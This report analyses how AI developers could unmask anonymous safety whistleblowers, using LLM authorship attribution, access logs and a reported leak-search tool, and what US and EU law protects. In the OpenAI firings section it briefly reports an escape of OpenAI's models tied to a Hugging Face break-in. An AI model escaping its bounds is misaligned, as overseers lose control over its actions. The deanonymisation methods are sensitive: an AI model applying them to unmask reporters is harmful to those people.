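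Cryptographers have designed fingerprinting codes for cases where recipients combine their copies. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains them with the example of a distributor who sends a film to several reviewers before its release. If some reviewers splice together scenes from their own copies, the code still lets the distributor identify one of them, as long as no more than a set number colluded. The distributor can't expect to catch more than one, because the group could leak a single member's copy unchanged.

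These codes can need a great many marks. According to *Answering n^{2+o(1)} Counting Queries with Differential Privacy is Hard* (2012), a well-known code by Boneh and Shaw needs roughly n³ marks for n users. That is on the order of 27 billion marks for 3,000 staff, and about a thousand for just ten recipients. Codes that guard against only a few colluders can be much shorter, but a two-page memo doesn't have room for many marks. Hidden marks in text therefore work mainly against someone who acts alone. A reporter may well have to act alone, since comparing copies means telling a colleague what she is planning.

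There is little public evidence that AI developers mark documents in this way.

### Identifying the author from the writing

A report that cites no document and quotes nothing still contains the reporter's own writing. Analysts have long tried to identify authors from their style, a practice called stylometry. Language models have recently become good at a broader version that also uses the author's choice of topics.

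The strongest evidence comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*. They used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so a model could not have memorised who wrote what. They gave each model one review at a time and asked who wrote it, without providing a list of candidates, writing samples or web access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

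These reviews are a fairly close match for safety reports, since both contain technical criticism by AI researchers who expect to stay anonymous. The main difference is probably length. A hotline message may be only a few paragraphs long, and the models were less accurate on shorter texts. For example, Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories.

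The risk varies widely across staff. Desai and colleagues also asked the models to rate their familiarity with each person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated 3, and for none by people it rated 0. A well-published safety researcher is therefore at much greater risk from this method than an engineer who has never written anything public.

But an AI model could attribute an engineer's unsigned report to a better-known researcher. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, 125 words from an unpublished draft. It named Piper, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Piper then tried messages from friends who had published little under their own names. The model failed to identify them, but it named others in the same circle of friends, including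 Piper. Friends pick up each other's writing habits, and colleagues presumably do too. An investigator who pasted in an unsigned report might therefore get the name of the best-known person on the author's team.

A model's stated confidence can help an investigator decide which guesses to trust. In Desai and colleagues' tests on recent online texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25%. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence.

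The explanations are less reliable than the models' answers. Piper found that the models' reasons for naming the right author were often nonsense. Desai and colleagues, by contrast, used Gemini with web search to check 5,414 factual claims in four models' explanations and found support for 96% of them. But a claim can be true without being the reason for the model's answer, and a fluent explanation may convince an investigator more than it should.

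#### When the investigator already has candidates

Unlike a stranger with a chatbot, an employer can use access logs to narrow down who wrote the anonymous report, and can compare its text with years of each employee's emails, chat messages and code.

Language models identify authors much more accurately when they have writing samples to compare. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reviews two experiments that used samples. In one, Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, chose among ten possible authors of film reviews and blog posts. Given one example of writing, it was right about 85% of the time. The other experiment identified the right author among hundreds of programmers about two-thirds of the time, using one sample of code from each. By contrast, *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) gave three open models only the candidates'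 names. The best model was right 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with 15, compared with 33% and 7% for random guessing.

Larger pools protect people less than one might expect, at least when the investigator has a lot of text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site. They removed names and links from the Hacker News accounts and used language models to match the two sets. They searched for similar profiles, had a model pick the most likely match, and gave no name when confidence was too low. With the confidence threshold set so that 90% of the names given were correct, the method found 68% of the matches in a pool of 1,000 accounts and 55% in a pool of 89,000.

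A company of 3,000 is well within that range. The experiment was easier than tracing a report, though, because the method could draw on each person's history of posts, and these people had all publicly linked their accounts. The method also relied mostly on biographical details, such as past employers and places of study, rather than writing style. A reporter who mentions spending three years on the evaluations team gives the same kind of clue.

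The match was always in the pool, too, which an investigator can't assume. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how often a named person is the right one:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the chance that the author is in the pool. If the author is in the pool, TPR is the chance that the method names the right person and FMR is the chance that it names someone else. FPIR is the chance that it names somebody when the author isn't in the pool. Suppose these three rates are 60%, 5% and 10%. If the author is 90% likely to be in the pool, about 91% of the names the method gives will be correct. If an investigator compares a report with one team's writing on a hunch that has a 10% chance of being right, the share of correct names falls to about 39%.

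An investigator can reduce these errors by keeping only the most confident matches. When Lermen and colleagues tested this on Reddit accounts, they could still find about 9% of the true matches, with 90% of the reported matches correct, even if only one search in 10,000 had a match to find. This method would identify few reporters, but the consequences for them would be serious.

Colleagues can be hard to tell apart because they work on the same things. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper with five possible authors, all experts in the field. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, ranked the true author first 42% of the time. They compare this with 11% for twenty graduate researchers, but the human result is a poor baseline because random guessing would have scored 20%.

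In a harder version, Gloire and Mitra chose candidates whose research overlapped more closely. The model's shortlists averaged 2.78 names out of five and included the true author 51% of the time, compared with about 56% for random shortlists of that size. So an older model, given only an abstract, did not help distinguish between people who did similar work. An investigator faces the same task after using access logs to narrow the suspects to a single team.

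Newer models can do much better when they have the full text. Desai and colleagues used 34 recent papers about language technology to test how much the topic alone reveals about who wrote a paper. Opus 5.5 named one of a paper's authors 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the main text. Some of this information overlaps with the access logs, because a report's topic points to much the same people as the list of who opened the relevant files. The rest of the text can still help to distinguish between those people.

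#### How much disguise helps

A reporter can ask an AI model to rewrite her text to disguise her style. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini do this to a separate set of private peer reviews, the share that Opus 5.5 and Gemini could attribute fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, the share fell only from 35% to 31% with Opus 5.5, probably because so much of the evidence was in the content. References to one's own work are one example of such evidence. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of the public reviews that cited the reviewer's own papers, and in 17% of those that did not.

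Changing one's writing style by hand may not help much either. *StegoStylo* (2026), which discusses the danger to anonymous whistleblowers, warns that writing habits persist across topics and even after a writer tries to disguise them. It is also not enough for the compliance team to delete names before passing a report on. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that text without explicit identifiers can still contain enough clues to re-identify people, and that a stronger method of protecting the text made it considerably less useful.

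A rewriting tool is probably most useful when it removes details as well as style, but a report with fewer details is harder to investigate. The researcher would also need to run the tool outside the company, because using the company's own assistant would put her draft in its prompt log.

Writing style can also be imitated. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write Reddit comments in the style of particular users, giving it only their usernames and the forum. For 45% of the 166 users whom the model knew well and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user it had imitated. Someone could therefore write a report that a model would attribute to a colleague, so a match in style is weak evidence on its own, particularly against a well-known person.

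### OpenAI's reported leak-search tool

In early 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff used a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the team gives it the text of a news article about the company's internal affairs. The tool, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email, finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists the people who had access to them. Palazzolo's original report, in *Source*, describes the tool as cross-referencing articles with access logs.

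Both accounts rely on one unnamed source, and The Decoder includes no response from OpenAI. The Decoder says it is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone. It adds that OpenAI engineers had described an internal agent that answers complex questions using company data, including Slack and Google Docs, and suggests that the leak-search tool could be built on that agent.

If the report is right, the tool automates the first step of the worked example, finding the 240 people who opened the document. An investigator could do that by hand, but would first have to work out which document the information came from. A language model can search for the same fact in different words, so it may find the source document even when the leaker has paraphrased it. It may also find a chat channel with 12 members where someone repeated the fact, which would give the investigator a much shorter list of people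 to start with. Much of the threat comes from reducing the effort a search takes, as Lermen and colleagues argue about tracing people online. When a search takes minutes instead of days of a skilled investigator's time, it becomes worth running for minor leaks as well as serious ones.

Like any list drawn from logs, this one shows only who could have seen the information in a recorded place, so it leaves out anyone who heard it in conversation. People with broad access will also keep appearing on such lists even if they have leaked nothing.

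OpenAI has since said publicly that, in a different kind of case, its models helped it understand a hidden recording device and work out who had planted it. A security team found the device on 30 September 2026 behind a television in one of the company's San Francisco conference rooms (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). On 9 October the FBI arrested an engineering lead at the company on a charge of secretly recording conversations. It alleges that this person had asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met, and that cameras later recorded the same person checking behind the television.

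This was an investigation into alleged spying, and nothing in Forlini's account connects it with a safety report. But the FBI's evidence combines logged questions to a workplace tool with camera footage, much as the worked example combines access logs with meeting attendance. The reported leak-search tool starts from a piece of text, so unless the company has technical controls to prevent it, someone on the security team could paste in an unsigned safety report instead of a news article and get the same kind of list.

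## Telling a leak, a theft and a protected report apart

Once a company has identified who took or shared information, whether it may punish that person depends on what they did. US law treats a leak, a theft and a protected report very differently, but all three can look the same in the company's logs.

### What separates the three

In a leak, someone passes confidential information to a recipient the company hasn't authorized. In a theft, someone takes the company's information without permission, for their own benefit or someone else's. A report is protected if the law forbids retaliation for it.

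| | Leak | Theft | Protected report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Anyone the company hasn't authorised, such as a journalist | Often a rival or a new employer, but there may be no recipient yet | Someone the law names, such as an attorney general or a manager with power to act |
| Content | Anything confidential, important or not | Something valuable because it is secret, such as weights or training methods | Facts that give reasonable cause to believe in a breach of the law or a serious danger |
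| Purpose | Makes no difference | To benefit someone other than the owner | Usually makes no difference if the belief is reasonable |
| Means | Make no difference | Usually copying without permission | Can cost the employee protection, for example if she searched a manager's desk |

Logs show in detail how someone copied or sent material, but they show who received it only if the message went through the company's systems, and they show little about the sender's purpose. An analyst can't tell from a file name whether the contents would alarm a reasonable person. A security team's records are therefore weakest on content, which is central to whether the law protects a report.

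One act can fall into more than one category. An employee who sends a confidential evaluation to California's Attorney General may be leaking it as company policy defines a leak, while also making a protected report under state law. If an engineer copies a thousand design files for a new employer and also gives one of them to the Attorney General, the copying is theft, but giving the file to the Attorney General may be a protected report. The engineer is still responsible for the theft, but the company can't use it to justify retaliating for the report.

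Theft has a narrower meaning in criminal law than in civil law. To convict someone of stealing trade secrets under 18 U.S.C. §1832, prosecutors must show that the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. Copying files with that intent can be enough, even if nobody else receives them. In a civil suit, a company can rely on a disclosure that broke a duty of secrecy, whatever the motive, so it could bring a trade-secret claim against someone who gave technical details to a newspaper out of concern for public safety.

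### What US law protects

Four existing laws decide most of these cases for staff in California.

| Law | Whom it protects | Permitted recipients | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (Labor Code §1107.1) | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate | Forbids retaliation, and contracts that prevent disclosure |
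| Labor Code §1102.5 | Employees generally | Government and law-enforcement agencies, and people in the company with similar authority | Forbids retaliation for disclosing a suspected breach of the law |
| 18 U.S.C. §1833(b) | Any individual | Federal, state and local officials, a lawyer, or a court if the filing is under seal | Removes liability under trade-secret law |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Forbids anyone to impede the communication, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement |

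None of these laws lists journalists or private safety organisations among those who may receive a report. In comments quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on law and AI, said that California whistleblowers are protected from dismissal when they report internally or to the government, but not when they go to private third parties or the press. Bullock added that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations.

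That limit is defensible, because a private group may have no duty to keep the information safe, and a court would need some way to tell a serious safety organisation from one that a competitor funds. But few government offices have the expertise to judge whether a frontier model's test results are alarming, while some private evaluators do. An employee who isn't sure whether a result is dangerous may therefore have to choose between a recipient who can assess it and one she can safely send it to.

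SB 53's ban on retaliation applies to every developer above the Act's computing threshold, including those too small to be required to run an anonymous reporting channel. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the Act has been breached or that a catastrophic danger exists, so she is protected even if she turns out to be wrong.

Labor Code §1102.5 covers many more people but a narrower range of concerns, because the employee must reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. It also forbids retaliation against someone the employer merely believes has made or may make a protected disclosure, which helps an innocent person on an investigator's shortlist. However, the section exempts action against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and AI companies may well argue that unreleased evaluation results are trade secrets.

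The federal immunity in §1833(b) protects an employee from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when she discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't stop the company from dismissing her or suing her under a confidentiality agreement, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files she had no right to open. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with staff, and may lose the right to recover extra damages and legal fees from an employee whose agreement omits it.

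Rule 21F-17 is stronger but covers only possible violations of securities law. It could apply if a company told investors that a model had passed a safety test when it had failed. The SEC has enforced the rule against private companies as well as listed ones. Its first case, in 2015, was against KBR, an engineering company. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without approval from its legal department. KBR paid a $130,000 penalty, even though the SEC had found no one who stayed silent because of the statement. An AI company that tells staff to keep a leak investigation secret could make the same mistake. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements restricted their communications with regulators.

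Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill specifically for AI staff, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. The Act would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Reports would again have to go to officials or people inside the company, so the Act wouldn't protect someone who went to a newspaper or a private evaluator. It does not appear to have become law, and it will have to be reintroduced if both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

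### When an employee takes documents

A safety report is more convincing with documents attached, but security software looks for people copying them. US courts have mostly dealt with this problem in discrimination and fraud cases. SB 53 is less than a year old, so a court hearing a case under it would probably borrow from those decisions.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, took a strict view in *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter* (1996). After missing a promotion, O'Day searched a supervisor's desk, copied confidential documents and showed them to a colleague. The court held that discrimination law did not protect these actions, partly because it did not want to encourage employees to search private files for evidence.

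In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), the Sixth Circuit set out six factors for such cases:

- how the employee got the documents
- who received them
- what they contained, including how confidential they were and how relevant to the complaint
- why the employee handed them over
- what the employer's privacy policy covered
- whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy

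Niswander gave her lawyers confidential insurance files that had little to do with her discrimination claim, and she lost. So, at least under this test, sending documents to a lawyer is not enough to make the disclosure protected.

The amount an employee takes also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee preparing a fraud case had copied almost 11 gigabytes of company data. The Ninth Circuit saw some merit in exempting whistleblowers from confidentiality agreements, but held that such an exemption could not cover copying on that scale. An employee would have to show why taking those particular documents was reasonably necessary. A federal court in San Diego was more sympathetic in *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2017). Erhart, an internal auditor at a bank, had copied files and sent some of them to a relative for safekeeping. The court refused to reject his whistleblower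 defence before trial, because a jury might find that he had acted reasonably to preserve evidence.

Even an employee who qualifies for the trade-secret immunity might have to go through much of a lawsuit before the defence succeeds. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), cameras recorded Loftus, an insurance manager, carrying documents out of the office, and he gave them to his lawyer. He asked the court to dismiss Unum's trade-secret claim, citing the immunity in §1833(b). The court refused because the immunity was a defence that needed evidence, and he had not yet shown what was in the documents or how he meant to use them.

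### Four hard cases

#### A researcher sends an evaluation result to a regulator

Suppose a new model gives dangerously useful help in a biological-weapons test, and a safety researcher emails the result to California's Attorney General. Her email may set off a DLP alert and violate company policy. SB 53 will probably still protect her if she has reasonable cause to believe the result reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

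A bad score alone doesn't show that the company has broken the law, since the company may be fixing the model before release. Her position is stronger if the company has also published a misleading statement about the risk, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on Labor Code §1102.5, and may have no protection unless the company has made such a statement.

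If she sends the same email to the European Commission instead, neither SB 53 nor the federal trade-secret immunity covers it, because they list only American authorities. European law might protect her, depending on where she works and what she reports.

#### She sends it to an outside evaluator already working with the lab

An evaluator's contract may already entitle it to see the result, in which case the employee who sent it has leaked nothing. But an evaluator hired to examine one incident isn't necessarily allowed to see everything about the next model. The company needs to compare what the employee sent with the contract and with any instructions managers gave her.

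Leaks, thefts and protected reports are much harder to tell apart when the rules on sharing are informal. Researchers may have sent drafts to evaluators for months without anyone objecting, and the company may then treat the same practice as misconduct. An access log can't settle a disagreement about what a researcher had permission to do.

If she did go beyond her permission, whistleblower law gives her little protection, because the evaluator is a private organisation. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures made "indirectly" to an official, so she might rely on it if the evaluator had agreed to pass the result in confidence to a government agency. That argument would be weak if she was only asking for a second opinion.

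#### She copies files as evidence and gives them to a lawyer

If an employee copies 20 files to a USB drive, the records from her laptop will look like preparation for a theft, and asking her about it may not help much. Google appears to have believed Ding when he said his files were evidence of his work, so a security team has good reason to check such an explanation.

Federal law protects her from a trade-secret claim if she gave the files to the lawyer in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Whether she keeps her job is more likely to depend on factors like those in *Niswander*. Copying twenty files about one evaluation that she could open as part of her work would be much easier to defend than copying the team's whole shared drive. Giving the lawyer only a list of the files would be safer still, unless she had reason to fear that someone would delete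 them.

#### She reports internally, and the same facts appear in the press

Her internal report may be protected, but the disclosure to the press isn't, and the company may not know who made it. She is an obvious suspect because she knew the facts and was unhappy about them.

Suppose that 30 people knew, and that her unhappiness makes her five times as likely to have contacted a journalist as any of the other 29. The chance that she did it is 5 / (5 + 29), or about 15%. If ten compliance staff and executives also learned the information from her report, 40 people knew by the time the article appeared, and the chance falls to 5 / (5 + 39), or about 11%. She is still the most likely individual, but an investigator who accuses her would be wrong almost nine times in ten.

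If the company fires her for the leak, she can argue that it really fired her for the report. If she shows that the report played a part, SB 53 requires the company to prove that it would have fired her anyway, which is hard to do with a list that names her among 40 people who knew.

### Three disputed dismissals

In each dispute below, the company said it dismissed someone for mishandling information, and the person gave a different explanation. All of them worked under their own names, and none of the accounts shows the company unmasking an anonymous reporter.

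#### Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2021

Mitchell founded Google's Ethical AI team and led it with Timnit Gebru. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru.

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell's company account. Axios reported that she had been using scripts to search her messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. Google said its security systems had detected an account taking thousands of files and sharing them with several external accounts. It fired Mitchell on 19 February, saying a review had confirmed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

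Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity, and to speak up about Gebru's dismissal. Neither side disputes that Google locked her account, investigated and then fired her. They disagree about whether Google fired her because of the files or because of her criticism.

Monitoring clearly played a part, since Google said that an automated system had detected the transfer. But the number of files and external accounts mostly describes how the files were transferred. If the files showed discrimination and the accounts belonged to a lawyer, Mitchell would have had a much better case than if she had copied unrelated business plans. The number of files and the presence of colleagues' private data would have counted against her under decisions such as *Cafasso*.

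#### Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024

Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. The report cited one person with knowledge of the situation and said it wasn't clear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which worked on keeping future, more capable AI under human control. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

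In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its main technical secrets. After a security incident, he said, he shared the memo with some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason for firing him instead of warning him again.

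The alleged leak involved a different document, a paper about preparing for advanced AI. Aschenbrenner said he had removed what he considered sensitive and sent the paper to three outside researchers for comments. According to him, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because the company's leaders had said similar things in public.

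OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised internally, including with the board, did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. Both sides agree that he raised the concerns, and he accepts that he sent a document outside the company. They disagree about how much the security memo contributed to his dismissal, and he denies that the document contained anything confidential.

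If his account is right, he made an internal safety report and also did something OpenAI considered a leak. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably cover the security memo, since it expressly includes weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI. The Act wouldn't cover sending the other document to private researchers. A court would have to decide whether the memo contributed to the dismissal, and whether OpenAI would have fired him without it.

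Aschenbrenner's own account is that OpenAI went through his digital records, including messages and documents, and found the alleged leak there. If so, the company used its stored records after it had begun investigating him, whereas in Mitchell's case an automated alert came first.

#### Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, 2026

An Associated Press report by Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives the basic facts. OpenAI said on 9 October that it had parted ways with the three after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers had by then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, saying that communications about their dismissals were discouraging others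 from speaking freely.

Two of the fired safety team members had worked on the investigation into the escape of OpenAI's models and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to audit the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give specific reasons or link the firings to METR.

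The three gave different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that internal policies were still being written during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. They maintain that senior staff supported this work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Both accounts resemble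 the case of the outside evaluator, where the answer depends on what the company had allowed.

Wang's case is about access, and her explanation doesn't involve giving anything to an outsider. According to the letter, she had permission to use the executive's email for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. Messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. If this is accurate, a log might correctly show that her account opened the message but not that she did so by mistake.

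On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns the technique had raised. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of the leak and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of giving the story to The Information.

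Press accounts of what they allegedly shared don't quite match. Nolan, citing Bloomberg, writes that some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. It also places the dismissals after the arrest of the engineer accused of bugging a conference room, but the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, eight days before that arrest.

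Later in the month, more detail emerged in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's policy lists the use of unauthorised communication channels as misconduct, so the chats might have broken a rule whatever they contained. But the setting doesn't show what the researchers wrote. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide misconduct, and once the messages are gone, a leak is harder for the company to prove and for the researchers to disprove.

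Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October and called the three fired researchers "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

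The lawmakers' letter describes another act that more easily fits the definition of a protected report. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Staff can report to executives under SB 53, so the law would protect such a warning if the employees were in covered roles and their concern met the Act's other conditions.

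Bullock's comments suggest that the three researchers would have little protection for sharing information with outside groups, and Nolan agrees. But Bullock was speaking before they had published their letter, and withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire them. The researchers could still have a claim if concerns they had raised inside OpenAI contributed to their firing. They would have to show that those concerns met SB 53's conditions, and OpenAI could respond with evidence that it would have fired them just for sharing the information.

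It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI used access logs, DLP alerts or laptop telemetry against the researchers it fired. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company as describing a "thorough investigation", which could have included any of these. The reported phone checks were part of a specific investigation, not routine monitoring of company devices. The email incident is the part most likely to have left an entry in a company log, but OpenAI could have learned of it without one, because Wang says she reported it herself.

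## Rules against seeking a reporter's identity, and three cases that tested them

Retaliation law applies once an employer has acted against someone. It doesn't settle whether a company may try to find out who sent an anonymous report. An employee who loses her anonymity can't get it back, even if nobody punishes her.

Many laws require the people who receive a report to keep the reporter's name secret. That duty not to reveal the name may not prevent an analyst from searching access logs to work it out, because nobody gave the analyst the name.

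### What the law forbids

SB 53 requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous reporting process, but it doesn't expressly forbid them to identify someone who uses it. An employee could argue that the process isn't "reasonable", or isn't anonymous at all, if the company uses its logs to trace who made a report. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a company could satisfy the Act with a web form that doesn't ask for a name, but a court would still have to accept it. SB 53 also forbids policies that prevent covered employees from making disclosures, which might rule out a standing policy of tracing reports. A single search by one manager would be harder to fit under that ban.

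The EU's Whistleblower Directive goes further. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied it to people who report breaches of that Act, including staff at AI developers. Article 16 of the Directive forbids disclosing a reporter's identity to anyone except the staff authorised to receive or follow up reports, unless she explicitly consents. The same rule covers any other information from which someone could deduce who she is. Disclosure is allowed where EU or national law requires it for an official investigation or a court case. Member states must penalise people who break this confidentiality rule.

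If a report contains clues to its author, these rules should stop a compliance officer from giving it to an unauthorised security analyst to run through a leak-search tool. But the Directive doesn't expressly forbid an analyst who hears that someone has complained from searching the company's logs to work out who it was. It also lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. If someone unmasks an anonymous reporter, Article 6 still protects her from retaliation, so the drafters evidently expected some reporters to be unmasked.

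The EU's General Data Protection Regulation fills part of the gap. Logs tied to a named account are personal data, so a company needs a lawful ground for keeping them and may generally reuse them only for purposes compatible with the original one. Companies usually justify security logs by their interest in protecting their systems. Identifying who wrote a lawful complaint is a different purpose, and a company would struggle to show it was compatible. But the company could describe the same search of its logs as a leak investigation, which fits the original purpose well.

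The European Court of Human Rights set out a broader test for workplace monitoring in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A private company had recorded an engineer's messages on a work account for just over a week, including personal ones to his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him for using its equipment for private purposes. By 11 votes to six, the court held that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life. It told national courts to consider:

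- whether the employer gave notice in advance
- how much it monitored, and how intrusively
- what reason it had
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what the monitoring led to for the employee
- what safeguards he had

An employer can't pass this test just by telling staff they have no privacy. Secret monitoring can sometimes pass it, though. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket whose managers had good reason to suspect staff of serious theft. An AI company could make a similar case if it suspected someone of copying weights, but not if it only wanted to know who had complained.

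British financial regulators require banks to have effective arrangements for reports from people who ask for confidentiality or choose not to give their names. Banks must also take reasonable measures against victimisation and have a "whistleblowers' champion" to oversee the system. These rules took full effect on 7 September 2016, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two main regulators, reproduces them in its *Final Notice* (2018) on the chief executive of Barclays. The rules do not expressly ban looking for an anonymous reporter.

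The clearest ban applies to US federal agencies. Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed in October 2011, set up insider-threat programmes to protect classified information but bars them from seeking to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower law protects. Because the ban includes detection, it covers a search for the person who made such a disclosure even if nobody punishes them.

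| Rule | Who must follow it | Keeping a known reporter's name secret | Searching for an anonymous reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large AI developers | No express duty | No express ban, but the company must provide an anonymous channel |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Most employers with at least 50 workers | Required, including for clues to identity | No express ban, but data-protection law may prevent it |
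| UK financial rules | Banks and some other financial firms | Arrangements must handle requests for confidentiality | No express ban, but arrangements must handle anonymous reports |
| Executive Order 13587 | US agencies' insider-threat programmes | No express duty | Programmes must not seek to detect protected disclosures |

### The FDA's monitoring of five scientists

Robert Smith and several colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) believed that managers were approving unsafe medical devices. They took their concerns to Congress and to Barack Obama's presidential transition team, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), a staff report prepared for two senior Republicans. Meanwhile, newspapers published details from manufacturers' confidential applications.

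The FDA first turned to an access log. On 1 October 2009, FDA managers heard a journalist quote an internal memo in a phone interview, and the same day they requested an audit of who had opened the relevant files. The audit identified Smith as the only person who had opened them without a valid reason, according to the *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014) by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the health department that includes the FDA. The review calls him Scientist 1. The audit's finding depended on a judgement about who needed to see the files.

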